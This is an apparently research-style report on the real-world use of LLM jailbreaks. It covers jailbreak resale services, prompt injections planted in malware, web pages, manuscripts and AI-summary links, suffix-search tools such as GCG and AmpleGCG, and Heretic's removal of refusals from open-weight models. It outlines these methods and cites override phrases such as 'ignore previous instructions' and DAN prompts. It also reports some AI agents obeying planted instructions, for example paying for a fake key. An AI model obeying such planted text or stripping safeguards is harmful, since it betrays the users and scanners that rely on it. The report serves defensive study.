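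Trim said that the instructions for Opus were a modified version of a leaked Fable 5 system prompt. Maor considers the leak very significant because attackers who know the exact wording of a model's rules can write prompts to get around each one. But Trim gave the modified prompt to Opus, a different model. A model's other safeguards also remain in place when attackers know its system prompt.

The product automatically searches websites for weaknesses, but nothing in Maor's account suggests that it searches for jailbreaks. It uses instructions that Trim wrote or adapted in advance, much as the Android malware PROMPTSPY gives Gemini a fixed role.

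### Access to a jailbroken service

Services like Xanthorox, which resell jailbroken commercial models, had appeared by 2024, when the security company Trend Micro described a trend of "jailbreak-as-a-service". The most detailed study of such services is *Malla* (2024), which covers their first year. Lin, Liao and colleagues collected 13,353 listings from nine underground markets and forums between November 2022 and October 2023. Only 25 advertised a "Malla", their term for a malicious application built on a language model. These listings promoted 14 services, and the researchers obtained samples of nine. They also found 198 public chatbots on the hosting sites Poe and FlowGPT that would produce malicious code, phishing emails or scam websites.

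Lin and colleagues recovered 182 different jailbreak prompts from these services and chatbots. They found three in the services' source code and 127 on the chatbots' web pages. They extracted the other 52 by getting chatbots to repeat their hidden instructions.

The prompts were very similar to 744 public jailbreaks from earlier collections. Typical words included "character", "roleplay", "evil" and "DAN". The service EscapeGPT cast the model as an evil confidant, as did a free prompt on JailbreakChat. Lin and colleagues give no figure for machine-written prompts, but this vocabulary suggests that the prompts were the usual role-play stories. Like Shen and colleagues' collection, their study is also limited by its timing, because most of the period it covers came before GCG.

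Lin and colleagues paid for WormGPT, FraudGPT and BLACKHATGPT but never received access. WormGPT's cryptocurrency accounts still took in $28,325 in less than two months. The services that did work produced 22 programs that compiled and were meant to exploit two known vulnerabilities, but none succeeded.

More recent products often have similar contents. The security company Rapid7 found that current tools with the WormGPT name share no code with the original, and that many are thin layers over commercial models. Other researchers have taken individual products apart or tested them:

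- ThreatDown, the business security arm of Malwarebytes, studied the code of Kriminal, which operates openly on the web. SiliconANGLE's *Criminal AI tool Kriminal is mostly just Grok with a jailbreak* (2026) gives its prices.
- Sophos tested Luciferus, a service on Exploit that its seller offers as an alternative to jailbreaking ChatGPT or Claude. Markovic (2026), in *Uncensored AI sold on hacking forum as alternative to ChatGPT and Claude*, reports the results.
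- The Russian security company Positive Technologies and ITMO University analysed the leaked source code of an unnamed "hacker AI", according to Kommersant's *В даркнете продают обычные нейросети под видом «хакерского ИИ» за $60–700* (2026).

| Product | Examined by | What it ran on | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| EscapeGPT (2023) | Lin and colleagues | GPT-3.5 with a role-play jailbreak | $64.98 a month |
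| WolfGPT (2023) | Lin and colleagues | An older OpenAI model that rarely refused, with no jailbreak | $150 |
| Kriminal (2026) | ThreatDown | Mainly Grok, with a jailbreak | From $12.99 a month |
| Luciferus (2026) | Sophos | Possibly Qwen, an open-weight model | $35 to $75 a month on the forum |
| Unnamed "hacker AI" (2026) | Positive Technologies and ITMO | An open Mistral model | $60 to $700 for products of this type |

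Sellers often hide how simple these services are. According to SecureWorld's *Uncensored AI Service Tied to Grok, Despite Its No-Jailbreak Claims*, Kriminal is advertised as "not a jailbreak wrapped around someone else's API", but its code, system prompt and answers all point to Grok. The unnamed service's system prompt instructed the Mistral model to pose as an AI without restrictions. Its seller advertised automatic port scanning and viruses that change their own code, but neither function existed. The model mostly summarised public articles about cybersecurity. About 200 of the service's more than 4,000 registered users had paid.

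Luciferus did some of what its seller promised. When Sophos asked it for a simple program to control someone else's computer remotely, it supplied source code, which the researchers didn't run. Such services need no jailbreak, so they are poor evidence about how people make jailbreaks. They also seem to be a small part of forum trade. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) covers 16,106 listings from three forums, and only 32 of those listings involved uncensored models. Twenty of the 32 promoted applications, and in the other 12 users explained how to build one.

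Sellers also trade in ordinary accounts and API keys, whose buyers still have to deal with refusals themselves. Google's researchers have seen access to models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on sale at discounts of up to 97%, according to IT之家's *黑客在暗网兜售AI模型访问权限，最低价仅有正版3%* (2026), which cites the Financial Times. Some sellers promise free replacements if the provider bans an account. That guarantee could help someone running an attacker-model loop, whose many failed attempts might trigger a ban, but Google does not link the guarantee to such attacks.

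### Software that searches for jailbreaks

ZeroFox, Sophos, Maor, and Lin and colleagues don't describe anyone selling an optimized suffix, sharing GCG code or advertising an automatic jailbreak generator. A few forum products sound similar but do something else. For example, a member of one English-language forum promoted Metatron, a free program that runs on the user's own computer. Its AI model works in a loop to analyse the results of network scans and suggest ways to break in, but it doesn't rewrite prompts to overcome another model's refusals.

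The lack of examples is weaker evidence than the size of the studies might suggest. Lin and colleagues looked for services that write malicious code, phishing emails or scam pages, so they would have excluded a program that only generates jailbreaks. Shen and colleagues collected prompts rather than software. Both teams could have collected prompts written by a program like PAIR without knowing it. Sophos and ZeroFox describe selected posts and do not report how many they checked.

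Some users also keep their best jailbreaks private. Shen and colleagues found Discord users who asked others not to post their jailbreaks publicly because they feared developers would notice. One family of prompts took 142 days to spread from Discord to Reddit. Someone with a working jailbreak generator would have at least as much reason to keep it private.

An advert for a generator would also be weak evidence, because sellers invent functions, as they did with the unnamed "hacker AI". Researchers would have to examine the program to find out whether it searched for jailbreaks or just picked them from a list. Criminals have little reason to buy such software because most of the research code is free to download, so some could be using it even if no one sells it on a forum.

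## Do attackers plant optimized text for AI systems to read?

Criminals, businesses and academics plant instructions for AI systems in web pages, files and links, a practice known as indirect prompt injection. Nearly all the published examples are plain sentences, and none is confirmed to be an optimized string, although this is the kind of attack where optimized strings should be most useful.

A planted string can work on every AI system that reads it, while a jailbreak typed into a chat window gets one person an answer from one model. Unit 42 points out that a single malicious page can affect many users and systems. An attacker could therefore use the result of one long GCG search against many victims. The attacker also needs no account with the company that runs the model, so the company has no account to ban. The victim may never see the text, so it matters less if the string is gibberish.

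On the other hand, the attacker usually has to guess which model will read the string and what text will surround it. Suffixes often fail to transfer to other models, as Zou and colleagues found with Claude 2, so a string that works in the attacker's tests could easily fail on the victim's system.

### Text hidden in malware

Some malware contains text meant for the AI tools that help security companies examine suspicious files. The security company ESET found one example, which it named GuardBreaker, in a script used against a target in Ukraine, as The Hacker News reported in *Russia-Aligned UAC-0099 Plants Nuclear Weapon Prompt in Malware...* (September 2026). According to Help Net Security's *Russian hackers plant nuclear weapon prompt in malware*, the attackers were UAC-0099, a Russia-aligned group that has passed targets on to hackers linked to Russian military intelligence.

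UAC-0099 added a request for help making a nuclear weapon to the script. The request is in a comment, so the computer ignores it when it runs the code. The group apparently hoped that an AI scanner would refuse to continue before it reached the malicious part.

GuardBreaker is the reverse of a jailbreak, because the attacker wants the model to refuse. The attacker doesn't need a search program for this, since any obviously forbidden request might work. ESET calls it a "very simple attempt at prompt injection" and doesn't report that it fooled a scanner.

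Other attackers had already used the same trick in June 2026, in a series of malicious software packages. Schneier on Security's *Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis* (2026) describes a file that opens with fake system instructions and text about nuclear and biological weapons. ESET lists two more cases. In one, the attackers told any AI model reading the file to report the package as clean. In the other, they repeated "You're absolutely right!" tens of thousands of times, hoping to fill the model's context window. A few lines of code can produce that repetition. All of this text is readable, and none of it looks like the result of an optimization search.

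Less is known about FRUITSHELL, which Google Threat Intelligence Group included in its November 2025 report. FRUITSHELL is a reverse shell, a program that lets an attacker run commands on someone else's computer. It contains hard-coded prompts for getting past AI security tools, and Google has seen attackers use it in real operations, though it doesn't say how many. Google hasn't published the prompts or said who wrote them, so they could be readable text or gibberish.

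"Hard-coded" only means that the malware always carries the same prompts. Its author could have found them with a search program and pasted them in, though nothing in Google's description suggests this. FRUITSHELL is publicly available, so the attackers who use it didn't have to write the prompts themselves.

### Instructions on web pages

The largest study of planted web text is Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang's *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026). They scanned 1.2 billion web addresses from the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and added results from two search engines for internet-connected machines. They confirmed 15,387 planted instructions on 11,722 pages.

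Website operators planted 78% of these instructions on their own sites. Another 20% were in material that other people had posted on a platform, such as job adverts, and the rest were mostly in comments. Many of the instructions were defensive. About 4,100 were meant to stop AI systems from reusing personal or copyrighted material, and about 3,100 were meant to expose bots. Roughly 8,900 were meant to disrupt the AI system reading them, usually with a request for nonsense. Only 13 were meant to steal information.

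All of these instructions contain readable phrases, and most are copies or near-copies of each other. Khodayari and colleagues sorted them into 363 templates, 54 of which cover 95% of the instructions. The most common one tells the model to ignore its previous instructions and return random numbers. Another asks for a story about a topic that varies from page to page. It appears on 1,463 pages but only two hosts, so a script probably filled in the topics without searching for wording that works better.

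The planted instructions could have been worded much more effectively. Khodayari and colleagues tested 100 of them by asking 13 models to summarise the pages. Small models obeyed in 4.2% of trials and closed commercial models in 0.6%. Even so, most of the people who planted them don't seem to have experimented for long and then given up. Of the affected pages that the Internet Archive had also saved a year earlier, 66% already contained a planted instruction then.

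Google also scanned several editions of Common Crawl, each with 2 to 3 billion pages, and published the results in April 2026. It mostly found individual website owners running experiments or playing pranks. Few had used even the ready-made data-theft prompts that security researchers published in 2025. However, the number of malicious injections grew 32% between November 2025 and February 2026.

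One of Google's examples is an intricate prompt for getting AI assistants to promote a business. It seems to come from an automated suite for search engine optimization (SEO), the practice of making a website rank higher in search results. Google doesn't say whether the software tried out different wordings on a model or just filled in a template, so this example is harder to classify than the others.

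Unit 42 analysed injections that its security products had detected on the web. It gives percentages but no total. Social engineering, such as claiming special authority or using a DAN prompt, made up 85.2% of the jailbreak methods. Another 1.8% were "garbled text", Unit 42's term for instructions disguised with odd punctuation and broken-up phrases. Optimized suffixes, such as those GCG produces, also look garbled, so an analyst who didn't recognise one could put it in this category, but Unit 42 doesn't report any.

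The most elaborate page in Unit 42's collection was a scam advert for "military glasses". It contained 24 attempts to inject an instruction telling an AI advert checker to approve it. Some used invisible text, some used Base64 and others used several languages. Labels in the code numbered the layers and named the tricks. Trying many disguises at once is a crude alternative to searching for an effective one, because only one has to work. Unit 42 found no sign that the scammer had tested them against a model and kept the best, and it knows of no confirmed case in which such an attack worked on a real advert checker.

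The security company Zscaler found two more campaigns, which it describes in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*. Infosecurity Magazine reported on them in July 2026 in an article with the same title. In the first, a fake documentation page contained instructions for AI coding agents to buy a $3 licence key to fix an error. In the second, a copy of the cryptocurrency site DeBank contained hidden instructions for models to rank the copy first in search results. The text was readable in both cases, and Zscaler doesn't mention a tool for generating it.

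Plain text was enough to fool some models. Zscaler tested 26 models in an agent that could make payments, and 4 of them paid for the fake key. The scammer also had ten code repositories that linked to similar websites, on subjects from visa applications to restaurant bookings. One of these websites, about running shoes, is also among Unit 42's 12 published cases, so both companies had found this attacker's work.

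Forcepoint, another security company, found more signs of reuse. Sewani's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild* presents ten examples from live websites. According to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*, Forcepoint's researchers noticed the same templates on several sites and thought this might "suggest organized tooling". If so, the tool probably copied text, because separate runs of a search program would tend to produce different strings.

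### Instructions to AI reviewers

Some academics have hidden instructions in their manuscripts in case a reviewer uses AI to assess them. The newspaper Nikkei Asia found 17 such papers in 2025, with lead authors from 14 institutions, according to Schneier on Security's *Hiding Prompt Injections in Academic Papers*. Zhicheng Lin (2025) extended the search in *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review*. He found 18 such papers on the preprint server arXiv and published the full wording of every prompt.

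All 18 prompts are readable English, usually in white or tiny letters. Ten are instructions to give a positive review, and seven of those are identical. Three are instructions to recommend acceptance, two combine both instructions, and three outline in detail which strengths and minor weaknesses to mention. Lin thinks the prompts repeat because authors got them from each other, and he doesn't link any of them to a generator tool.

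These authors are a useful test case because most of the papers are in computer science, so many of them could probably have run GCG, and a better prompt might have helped them get a paper accepted. Lin found that hidden prompts had no effect in his tests when he explicitly asked the model for criticism. But the authors still used a sentence or two of ordinary text. Others may have been more careful, since an author can hide a prompt in the version sent to reviewers and remove it before posting the paper publicly.

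### Planted product recommendations

Companies also plant text to make AI assistants recommend them. Microsoft (2026) examined links to AI assistants that appeared in emails over 60 days and found 50 different prompts written for this purpose, from 31 companies. Many were behind buttons labelled "Summarize with AI". When a user clicks the button, an assistant opens with a prompt already filled in. The prompt contains a request for a summary and an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source.

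This differs slightly from text on a web page, because the user submits a prompt they didn't write. The user can also see it in the chat box, where gibberish would look suspicious. All the examples Microsoft published are readable, and the companies were legitimate businesses.

Microsoft traced the trend to publicly available tools such as CiteMET, a package of ready-made code for adding these buttons to a website. The Decoder also names AI Share URL Creator, which produces the links with one click. Both tools automate planting a prompt, but they insert fixed, readable text rather than searching for a more effective prompt. Neither Microsoft nor The Decoder describes them as testing prompts on a model or revising them.

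### What researchers have demonstrated

Researchers have built programs that search for better text to plant. *SIREN (Luring LLMs onto the Rocks)* (2026) uses PAIR to write web content that sways AI recommendations. *Give a Positive Review Only* (2025) describes a program that repeatedly revises a hidden prompt based on scores from a stand-in AI reviewer. In *SafeGEO*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested 22 kinds of attack in which sellers rewrite their web content, and found that flawed products entered an AI system's recommendations up to 83.2 percentage points more often. Professional testers have also automated this work. In *Building an Indirect Prompt Injection Workflow*, Guy (2026) used OpenAI's Codex to write, test and refine injections against a system running on Claude Sonnet models.

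### How hard did the scans look?

None of these investigators reports an optimized string outside research, but most searched for familiar phrases, which is a poor way to find one.

| Study | Where it looked | How it found suspicious text |
|---|---|---|
| Khodayari and colleagues | 1.2 billion web addresses, plus two search engines | 3,963 known phrases, then manual checks |
| Google | Several editions of Common Crawl | Popular phrases, then Gemini, then human review |
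| Lin | arXiv and four other preprint sites | Phrases such as "give a positive review" |
| Microsoft | Links to AI assistants in emails | Its published search queries use words such as "remember" |

Khodayari and colleagues considered measuring how improbable the text on each page was, which can reveal the gibberish that GCG usually produces, but decided this would take too much computing power for more than a billion pages. Their scan could still have found an optimized suffix near a phrase like "ignore previous instructions", because they extracted 1,000 characters of context around each match. The scan is therefore reasonable evidence that people rarely add such suffixes to the usual commands, but it provides little evidence about optimized strings that stand alone.

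Readable text that an attacker model has repeatedly refined would be even harder to identify, and the scans could miss it altogether. For example, a product description refined this way to appeal to AI systems might contain no commands and would look like ordinary advertising.

The web scans also missed places where a serious attacker might prefer to plant text. Common Crawl doesn't include private emails, private documents, or most social media. A website can also show an injection only to AI agents, in which case the archive would contain a harmless version of the page.

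## Who uses the published attack code and toolkits?

Anyone can download GCG, PAIR or a red-teaming toolkit for free, but the people known to use them are mostly researchers and professional testers. Attackers have adopted other free software, such as HexStrike, which helps them break into computer systems. One automatic search program, Heretic, has spread far beyond research. It removes refusals by editing an open-weight model instead of searching for a better prompt, and people have used it to make thousands of altered models.

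### Code from research groups

Zou and colleagues published the original GCG code on GitHub in July 2023, under a licence that lets anyone use and change it. As of April 2025, they had last changed it on 2 August 2024, according to the entry *Universal and Transferable Attacks on Aligned Language Models* in Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software. They now recommend nanoGCG, a cleaner version released in August 2024 that installs like an ordinary Python package, according to Starlog.

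Since 2024, it has been possible to skip GCG's slow search for suffixes. Liao and Sun (2024), in *AmpleGCG*, noticed that GCG tries a huge number of suffixes and keeps only the one with the lowest loss. When they also tested the discarded suffixes, they jailbroke a small Llama 2 model on 77% of requests instead of 20%, and found about 12,000 working suffixes for each successful request. They then trained a language model on pairs of requests and working suffixes to write new suffixes directly.

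The AmpleGCG model writes 200 adversarial suffixes for a request in about four seconds. Liao and Sun, of Ohio State University, tested it on 100 requests, more than half of which they chose because earlier searches had failed on them. For 99% of the requests, at least one of the 200 suffixes worked against Llama 2. Running a standard GCG search on each request took 122 hours in total and succeeded for 1%. On average, only about 11 of AmpleGCG's 200 suffixes worked, so a user still has to try many of them. Liao and Sun also reported a 99% success rate against a then-new version of GPT-3.5. They published the code and the trained models.

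Other groups have released code for their own papers. A team at EPFL, a Swiss university, published a program that randomly changes a suffix and keeps the changes that make the target model more likely to begin its reply with "Sure". The program needs the model's token probabilities but not its gradients. *Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models* (Meade, Patel and Reddy, 2025) came with code for making GCG suffixes and testing whether they transfer to other models.

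Researchers also publish benchmarks, which are standard sets of harmful requests with rules for scoring the answers. Zou and colleagues' AdvBench, which includes 520 harmful instructions, is one of the most widely used, and HarmBench and JailbreakBench are later examples. Benchmarks help researchers compare attacks, but they are of little use to an attacker who already has a request in mind.

Turning a paper into a working attack used to take a programmer's time. *Jailbreak Foundry* (Fang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) automated most of this work with three AI agents. One reads the paper and writes a plan, another writes the code, and a third compares the code with the plan and sends it back if anything is missing. The system then runs the attack under the conditions in the paper and compares its success rate with the published one. If the new rate is more than 10 percentage points lower, another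 agent looks for the cause and tries to fix it.

Fang and colleagues reproduced 30 attacks this way, in an average of 28 minutes each. For eight of them, the agents had no official code and worked from the paper alone. The reproduced success rates were almost the same as the published ones on average, though individual attacks ranged from 16 points lower to 20 points higher. The team, from the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, the University of Melbourne and Tsinghua University, built the system to keep benchmarks up to date, and its code is public. Derczynski and colleagues complained that research code needs a lot of modification, and this system makes that less of an obstacle for attackers as well as researchers.

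### What stars and downloads measure

GitHub users star a repository to bookmark it or show approval. They fork it, which makes a copy under their own account, to change the code or keep a version of it. Star and fork counts can therefore include people who never ran the program and miss people who did. Download counts can overstate the number of users because companies often have automated systems that fetch a package every time they test their own software. A single project can produce thousands of downloads this way.

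The star count below for *AmpleGCG* comes from Ecosyste.ms. The counts for *llm-attacks* (the original GCG code), *llm-adaptive-attacks* (the EPFL program) and *heretic* come from SourcePulse, a site that tracks GitHub projects.

| Software | What it produces | Stars | Date of count |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | Optimized suffixes | 3,836 | April 2025 |
| GCG | Optimized suffixes | 4,429 | May 2026 |
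| AmpleGCG | Optimized suffixes | 71 | October 2025 |
| EPFL program | Optimized suffixes | 377 | February 2026 |
| Heretic | Models that rarely refuse | 21,748 | May 2026 |

GCG gained about 600 stars in the 13 months between the two counts, while Heretic gained more than 21,000 in its first eight months. This large difference suggests that far more people are interested in Heretic, though star counts don't identify who uses either tool.

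AmpleGCG removed the long wait that makes GCG inconvenient, but its GitHub page had only 71 stars and seven forks a year and a half after release. Some people may have downloaded the trained models from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing AI models, without visiting the GitHub page. Still, the page would probably have attracted more attention if many hobbyists had wanted a quick source of suffixes.

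In April 2025 the GCG repository had 519 forks (copies of the code) and 63 open issues (bug reports and questions from users). The number of forks doesn't show why people copied the code.

### Looking for toolkits in attackers' hands

Finding a toolkit on an attacker's computer would be much better evidence of use than a download. The closest case is still the attacker in Unit 42's study, whose agent framework came with the "godmode" skill. The jailbreaks that Talos, Google and Anthropic describe include no optimized suffixes or attacker-model loops, the main things PyRIT could add to what attackers already do by hand.

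A toolkit could also leave traces in the records of the company that runs the target model. The red-teaming toolkit garak should be fairly easy to recognise, because many of its prompts are in its public code and the company can search for them. PyRIT is harder to recognise because it can rewrite its prompts or have an attacker model produce new ones. A company that finds garak's prompts still could not tell from them whether the sender was an attacker, because businesses that build products on its model may also run garak before release.

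### Why HexStrike appealed to attackers

State hackers use free public tools when they help with the break-in itself. One is HexStrike, which lets a language model run existing hacking programs and read the results. Google Threat Intelligence Group described a prompt to Gemini in which APT31 mentioned HexStrike.

Attackers have since used HexStrike and two other tools, Strix and OpenClaw, to survey targets, look for vulnerabilities and test attacks, according to SecurityBrief Asia's summary of a later Google report. In one case, a China-linked group used tools of this type to probe a Japanese technology company, though the summary doesn't specify which tools. They appeal to attackers because they can keep track of a long task, switch between programs and check whether a vulnerability is real, with little supervision. A group can therefore keep searching many systems for weaknesses without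 assigning a person to each one. Anthropic found several groups using PentAGI, which serves the same purpose.

Red-teaming toolkits such as garak and PyRIT give a tester a record of the many ways a model can fail, which a developer needs to fix it. A hacker only needs the model to help with the next step of an attack, and one working prompt may be enough. APT31 had access to software that automates hacking, but it tried to get Gemini's help by claiming a made-up identity, which anyone could do.

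Jailbreaking tools are also missing from Google's reports. *Our new report details the latest ways threat actors are misusing AI*, a short announcement of Google's February report, lists gathering information, creating phishing scams and developing malware as attackers' uses of AI. According to Gizmodo, Google was reporting by September 2026 that attackers had gone beyond simple prompts and built AI into several stages of their attacks. Attackers are willing to adopt complicated software, so a lack of technical skill can't fully explain why these reports don't mention jailbreaking tools.

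### What Heretic optimizes

Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, an independent developer, released Heretic in late 2025. It changes the model rather than the input, so it is not a jailbreak. It needs the model's parameters, so it works only on open-weight models, such as Llama, Gemma and Qwen. However, like GCG, it automatically tries many candidates and keeps those that lead to fewer refusals.

It automates a method called abliteration. In 2024, researchers found that many chat models have a pattern of internal activity that is strong when the model is about to refuse and weak otherwise. If someone edits the model's parameters to suppress this pattern, the model mostly stops refusing. It is hard to choose where and how strongly to edit, because a poor choice also makes the model worse at other tasks.

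According to its documentation, Heretic searches for edits that reduce the number of harmful requests the model refuses while keeping its answers to harmless requests as close as possible to the original model's. It measures this closeness with KL divergence, a standard measure that here compares how likely each model is to begin its reply with each possible token. The KL divergence is zero if the edit doesn't change these probabilities.

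The documentation gives results for Gemma 3, a Google model with 12 billion parameters:

| Version of Gemma 3 | Refusals per 100 harmful requests | KL divergence on harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 97 | 0 |
| First expert edit | 3 | 1.04 |
| Second expert edit | 3 | 0.45 |
| Heretic | 3 | 0.16 |

The experts had already removed nearly all the refusals by hand. In this example, Heretic's advantage was that it changed the model less and needed no expert. Heretic takes about 45 minutes to process an eight-billion-parameter Llama model on an RTX 3090, the gaming card that Xiao and colleagues used for their GCG experiments. Reporters also tried Heretic for a Financial Times investigation, which The Irish Times republished as *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* (2026). They removed the safeguards from Meta's Llama 3.3 in under ten minutes, without specialist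 hardware, and the altered model answered questions that the original had refused.

Easy installation cannot fully explain why Heretic has so many more followers than GCG, because nanoGCG installs the same way. A larger difference is that GCG gives users a suffix that may fail on the next request or model, while Heretic gives them a model that will answer most plain-language requests and that they can upload for people who never run Heretic.

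### How many models people have made

Most of the altered models are on Hugging Face, but the published counts differ because they include different things. The most detailed count, in 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), separates altered models from compressed copies, which other people make so that a model will run on an ordinary computer. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* traced links between models and datasets to find uncensored models that a keyword search might miss. Stokel-Walker's *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (2026), published on the news site Transformer, reported a later count based on labels.

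| Count | What it includes | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,471 | Uncensored models made by any method | January 2024 to March 2026 | 10a Labs |
| 8,164 | Compressed copies of uncensored models | January 2024 to March 2026 | 10a Labs |
| Over 11,000 | Uncensored models found by tracing links | August 2025 | *Consiglieres in the Shadow* |
| Over 3,500 | Models made with Heretic | May 2026 | Weidmann, in The Irish Times |
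| Over 6,500 | Models tagged "abliterated", "uncensored" or "heretic" | July 2026 | Stokel-Walker |

Other evidence makes Weidmann's figure plausible, although no one has more reason to promote Heretic. 10a Labs found no Heretic models in October 2025 and 132 in November, more than half of the new uncensored models that month. In the first quarter of 2026 the share was 54%. People published about 89 uncensored models a month before Heretic came out and about 338 a month afterwards. If Heretic's share was also about half in December, these figures imply roughly 800 Heretic models by early March. 10a Labs could not identify the method behind about a fifth of the models it counted, so the true number was probably higher. The total claimed in Heretic's documentation was "well over 1,000" in March and well over 3,000 in a May version on the software index PyPI.

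Heretic accounts for only part of the growth. If it produced about 54% of 338 models a month, other or unidentified methods produced about 155, still well above the earlier rate of 89.

Weidmann also told the Financial Times that people had downloaded Heretic models 13 million times. Some of those downloads could be repeated or automatic, so the figure isn't a count of users. On a Hugging Face list from June 2026, one Heretic version of Qwen 3.6 had 628,000 downloads but only 296 likes, though people rarely bother to like a model. Another Heretic model on the list had 823 downloads. These download counts show that a few models account for a large share of the total.

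### Who makes and uses the altered models

The makers of uncensored models seem to be mainly hobbyists. 10a Labs counted at least 1,055 accounts that had published one, up from about 640 before Heretic, and 61% of them had published only one. Heretic users tended to publish more, averaging 4.6 models each, and one altered models from 72 families in 79 days. Weidmann regards AI models as tools and told NPR that he objects to a few companies deciding what is acceptable (*These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*).

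Companies also offer uncensored models. Venice.ai, which sells access to many AI models, offers a Heretic version of the Chinese model GLM 4.7 Flash. It also paid the creator of Dolphin, an older family of uncensored models, to make a model for its service. Other people then published 73 compressed copies of that Dolphin model.

10a Labs searched GitHub for programs that use or recommend uncensored models and found 1,643. Of these, 37% were general chatbots and 16% were cybersecurity tools. 10a Labs classified 411 (25%) as explicitly malicious, meaning they were made for hacking, fraud, writing malware or producing content that exploits the lack of safeguards. The other 75% could have both legitimate and harmful uses. The 25% is a rough figure because GPT-5 did the sorting and no person checked a sample. It also doesn't measure how much the programs are used, and some may have no users.

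Few of these programs can be credited to Heretic. Dolphin models power 30% of them, including two from a developer who promises hacking help and malware. The number of new programs started to rise in mid-2025, months before Heretic existed. 10a Labs links the rise to Ollama, free software that lets people download and run a model with one command. Heretic greatly increased the supply of uncensored models, but people who build programs with such models often choose the one that is easiest to install.

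Site owners have done little to stop this. GitHub told the Financial Times that it bans material that directly supports attacks but allows code that someone could use to develop malware, because it has educational value. Hugging Face removed a model marketed for cyberattacks, as Stokel-Walker reported in November 2026, but left many other uncensored models online. Removing a model also has limited effect once copies exist. After one account's profile and its 936 compressed models disappeared from Hugging Face, 10a Labs found that downstream copies were still available.

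### Does Heretic still work on new models?

Developers could limit how far Heretic spreads by making refusals harder to remove. In *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?*, Young (2026) tested whether refusals are harder to remove from newer models, using five pairs of open-weight models, each with an older and a newer release. Young edited every model with Heretic 2.0, then used a separate classifier to count how many of 972 harmful requests each one still refused.

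With the established methods, which look for one or a few refusal patterns, the newer model's refusal rate after editing ranged from 1 percentage point lower than the older model's to 37 points higher. With Heretic's new default method, which adjusts the model's outputs without first looking for such a pattern, the difference ranged from 26 points lower to 34 points higher. One edit of Gemma 4 made the model refuse more often than before.

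Young ran the new method only once on each model, and results can vary between runs. Young also limited each search to 100 trials and a small change to the model, so a user who ran the search longer or accepted more damage to the model might remove more refusals.

Young's results also suggest that Heretic's own scores are approximate. Heretic counts refusals by looking for typical phrases near the start of a reply, so it can miss a reply that sounds willing but doesn't help. Young found that these counts matched the classifier's on average but differed by about 7 percentage points for each model. An edited model that scores 3 refusals out of 100 may therefore refuse noticeably more often in practice.

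## When people can choose, do they automate, and does it work better?

Contest organisers can often record both how people attacked a model and whether they succeeded, which download counts and forum posts can't show. In the two best-documented cases, people used some form of automation about 4% and 5% of the time, and they succeeded more often with it than by hand. However, the people who automated may also have been more skilled or persistent. In a separate comparison, a crowd of people did better than a search program.

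Contest attacks don't count as operational use, because contestants want prizes, practice or course credit. Organisers also tend to allow unlimited failed attempts, which should make automation more attractive to contestants than to a criminal who could lose an account.

### Ready-made suffixes in a student contest

In *Guarding the Guardrails* (Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues, 2025), 48 master's students at Sapienza University of Rome each had two hours to attack Minerva-7B, a small language model trained on Italian and English text. The nine tasks included getting the model to produce harmful information or reveal a hidden word. The researchers labelled all 1,364 conversations by technique.

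The organisers restricted the students' choice of method. They ruled out searching for new suffixes because time and computing resources were limited, but allowed students to paste in strings that earlier researchers had optimized and found to transfer between models. In 51 conversations, or 3.7% of the total, students relied mainly on these strings.

| Technique | Conversations | Successes | Success rate |
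|---|---|---|---|
| Ready-made optimized strings | 51 | 12 | 23.5% |
| Misleading the model gradually or with false examples | 198 | 34 | 17.2% |
| Role-play and fictional scenarios | 696 | 105 | 15.1% |
| Plain request, no technique | 110 | 7 | 6.4% |
| All conversations | 1,364 | 185 | 13.6% |

The optimized strings had the highest success rate of any broad category, but that rate is based on only 12 successes. The 95% confidence interval, the range of true rates that fit the data reasonably well, runs from about 14% to 37%, so the true rate could be lower than the 17.2% for gradual misleading or more than twice as high. Even this interval is probably too narrow, because it treats every conversation as independent, although the same student could have had several. The tasks also varied in difficulty. Attacks on one task succeeded 48% of the time, so a technique could look good because students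 used it on an easy task.

Some narrower hand-written techniques worked more often than the optimized strings. The old DAN prompts worked in 7 of 22 conversations, and "prefix injection" worked in 31.1%. In a common version of prefix injection, the user tells the model to begin its answer with a particular phrase. These students asked directly for the kind of opening that GCG tries to produce by searching for a string.

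The 3.7% figure is best read as a measure of copying published strings. Pasting one takes seconds, and most students still preferred to write their own. The contest provides no evidence about how many would have run GCG if the organisers had allowed it.

### Scripts on the Crucible platform

A much larger study covers people who could automate as much as they wanted. The security company Dreadnode runs Crucible, a free website where users practise attacking AI systems. In *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025), Dreadnode's researchers analysed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users on 30 challenges, from February 2024 to March 2025. In most challenges the user has to extract a "flag", a secret string that proves the attack worked. Users could type prompts into a chat page or send them from a program, for which Dreadnode provided sample Python code.

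"Automated" here includes both scripts that work through a list of variations and programs that revise their prompts in response to the answers. Users had only black-box access, so none of them could run GCG directly on the target.

Mulla and colleagues inferred from the data which users had automated their attempts. They grouped each user's attempts into sessions and looked at the number of requests, their timing and the internet addresses they came from. They marked any session with more than 1,000 requests as automated and any with 10 or fewer as manual. For less obvious cases, they trained a classifier and had two language models read the likely candidates for automation. They think they probably labelled some manual sessions as automated.

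The paper's summary gives the share of users who automated as 5.2%, but the detailed results show that this figure refers to pairs of one user and one challenge. Automation was involved in 347 of about 6,627 such pairs.

| How the user worked on a challenge | Pairs | Solved | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| By hand only | About 6,280 | About 2,990 | 47.6% |
| With a program only | 160 | 123 | 76.9% |
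| Both | 187 | 118 | 63.1% |

Together, the two groups that used a program succeeded 69.5% of the time, but they account for only about 7% of the solved pairs because many more people worked by hand.

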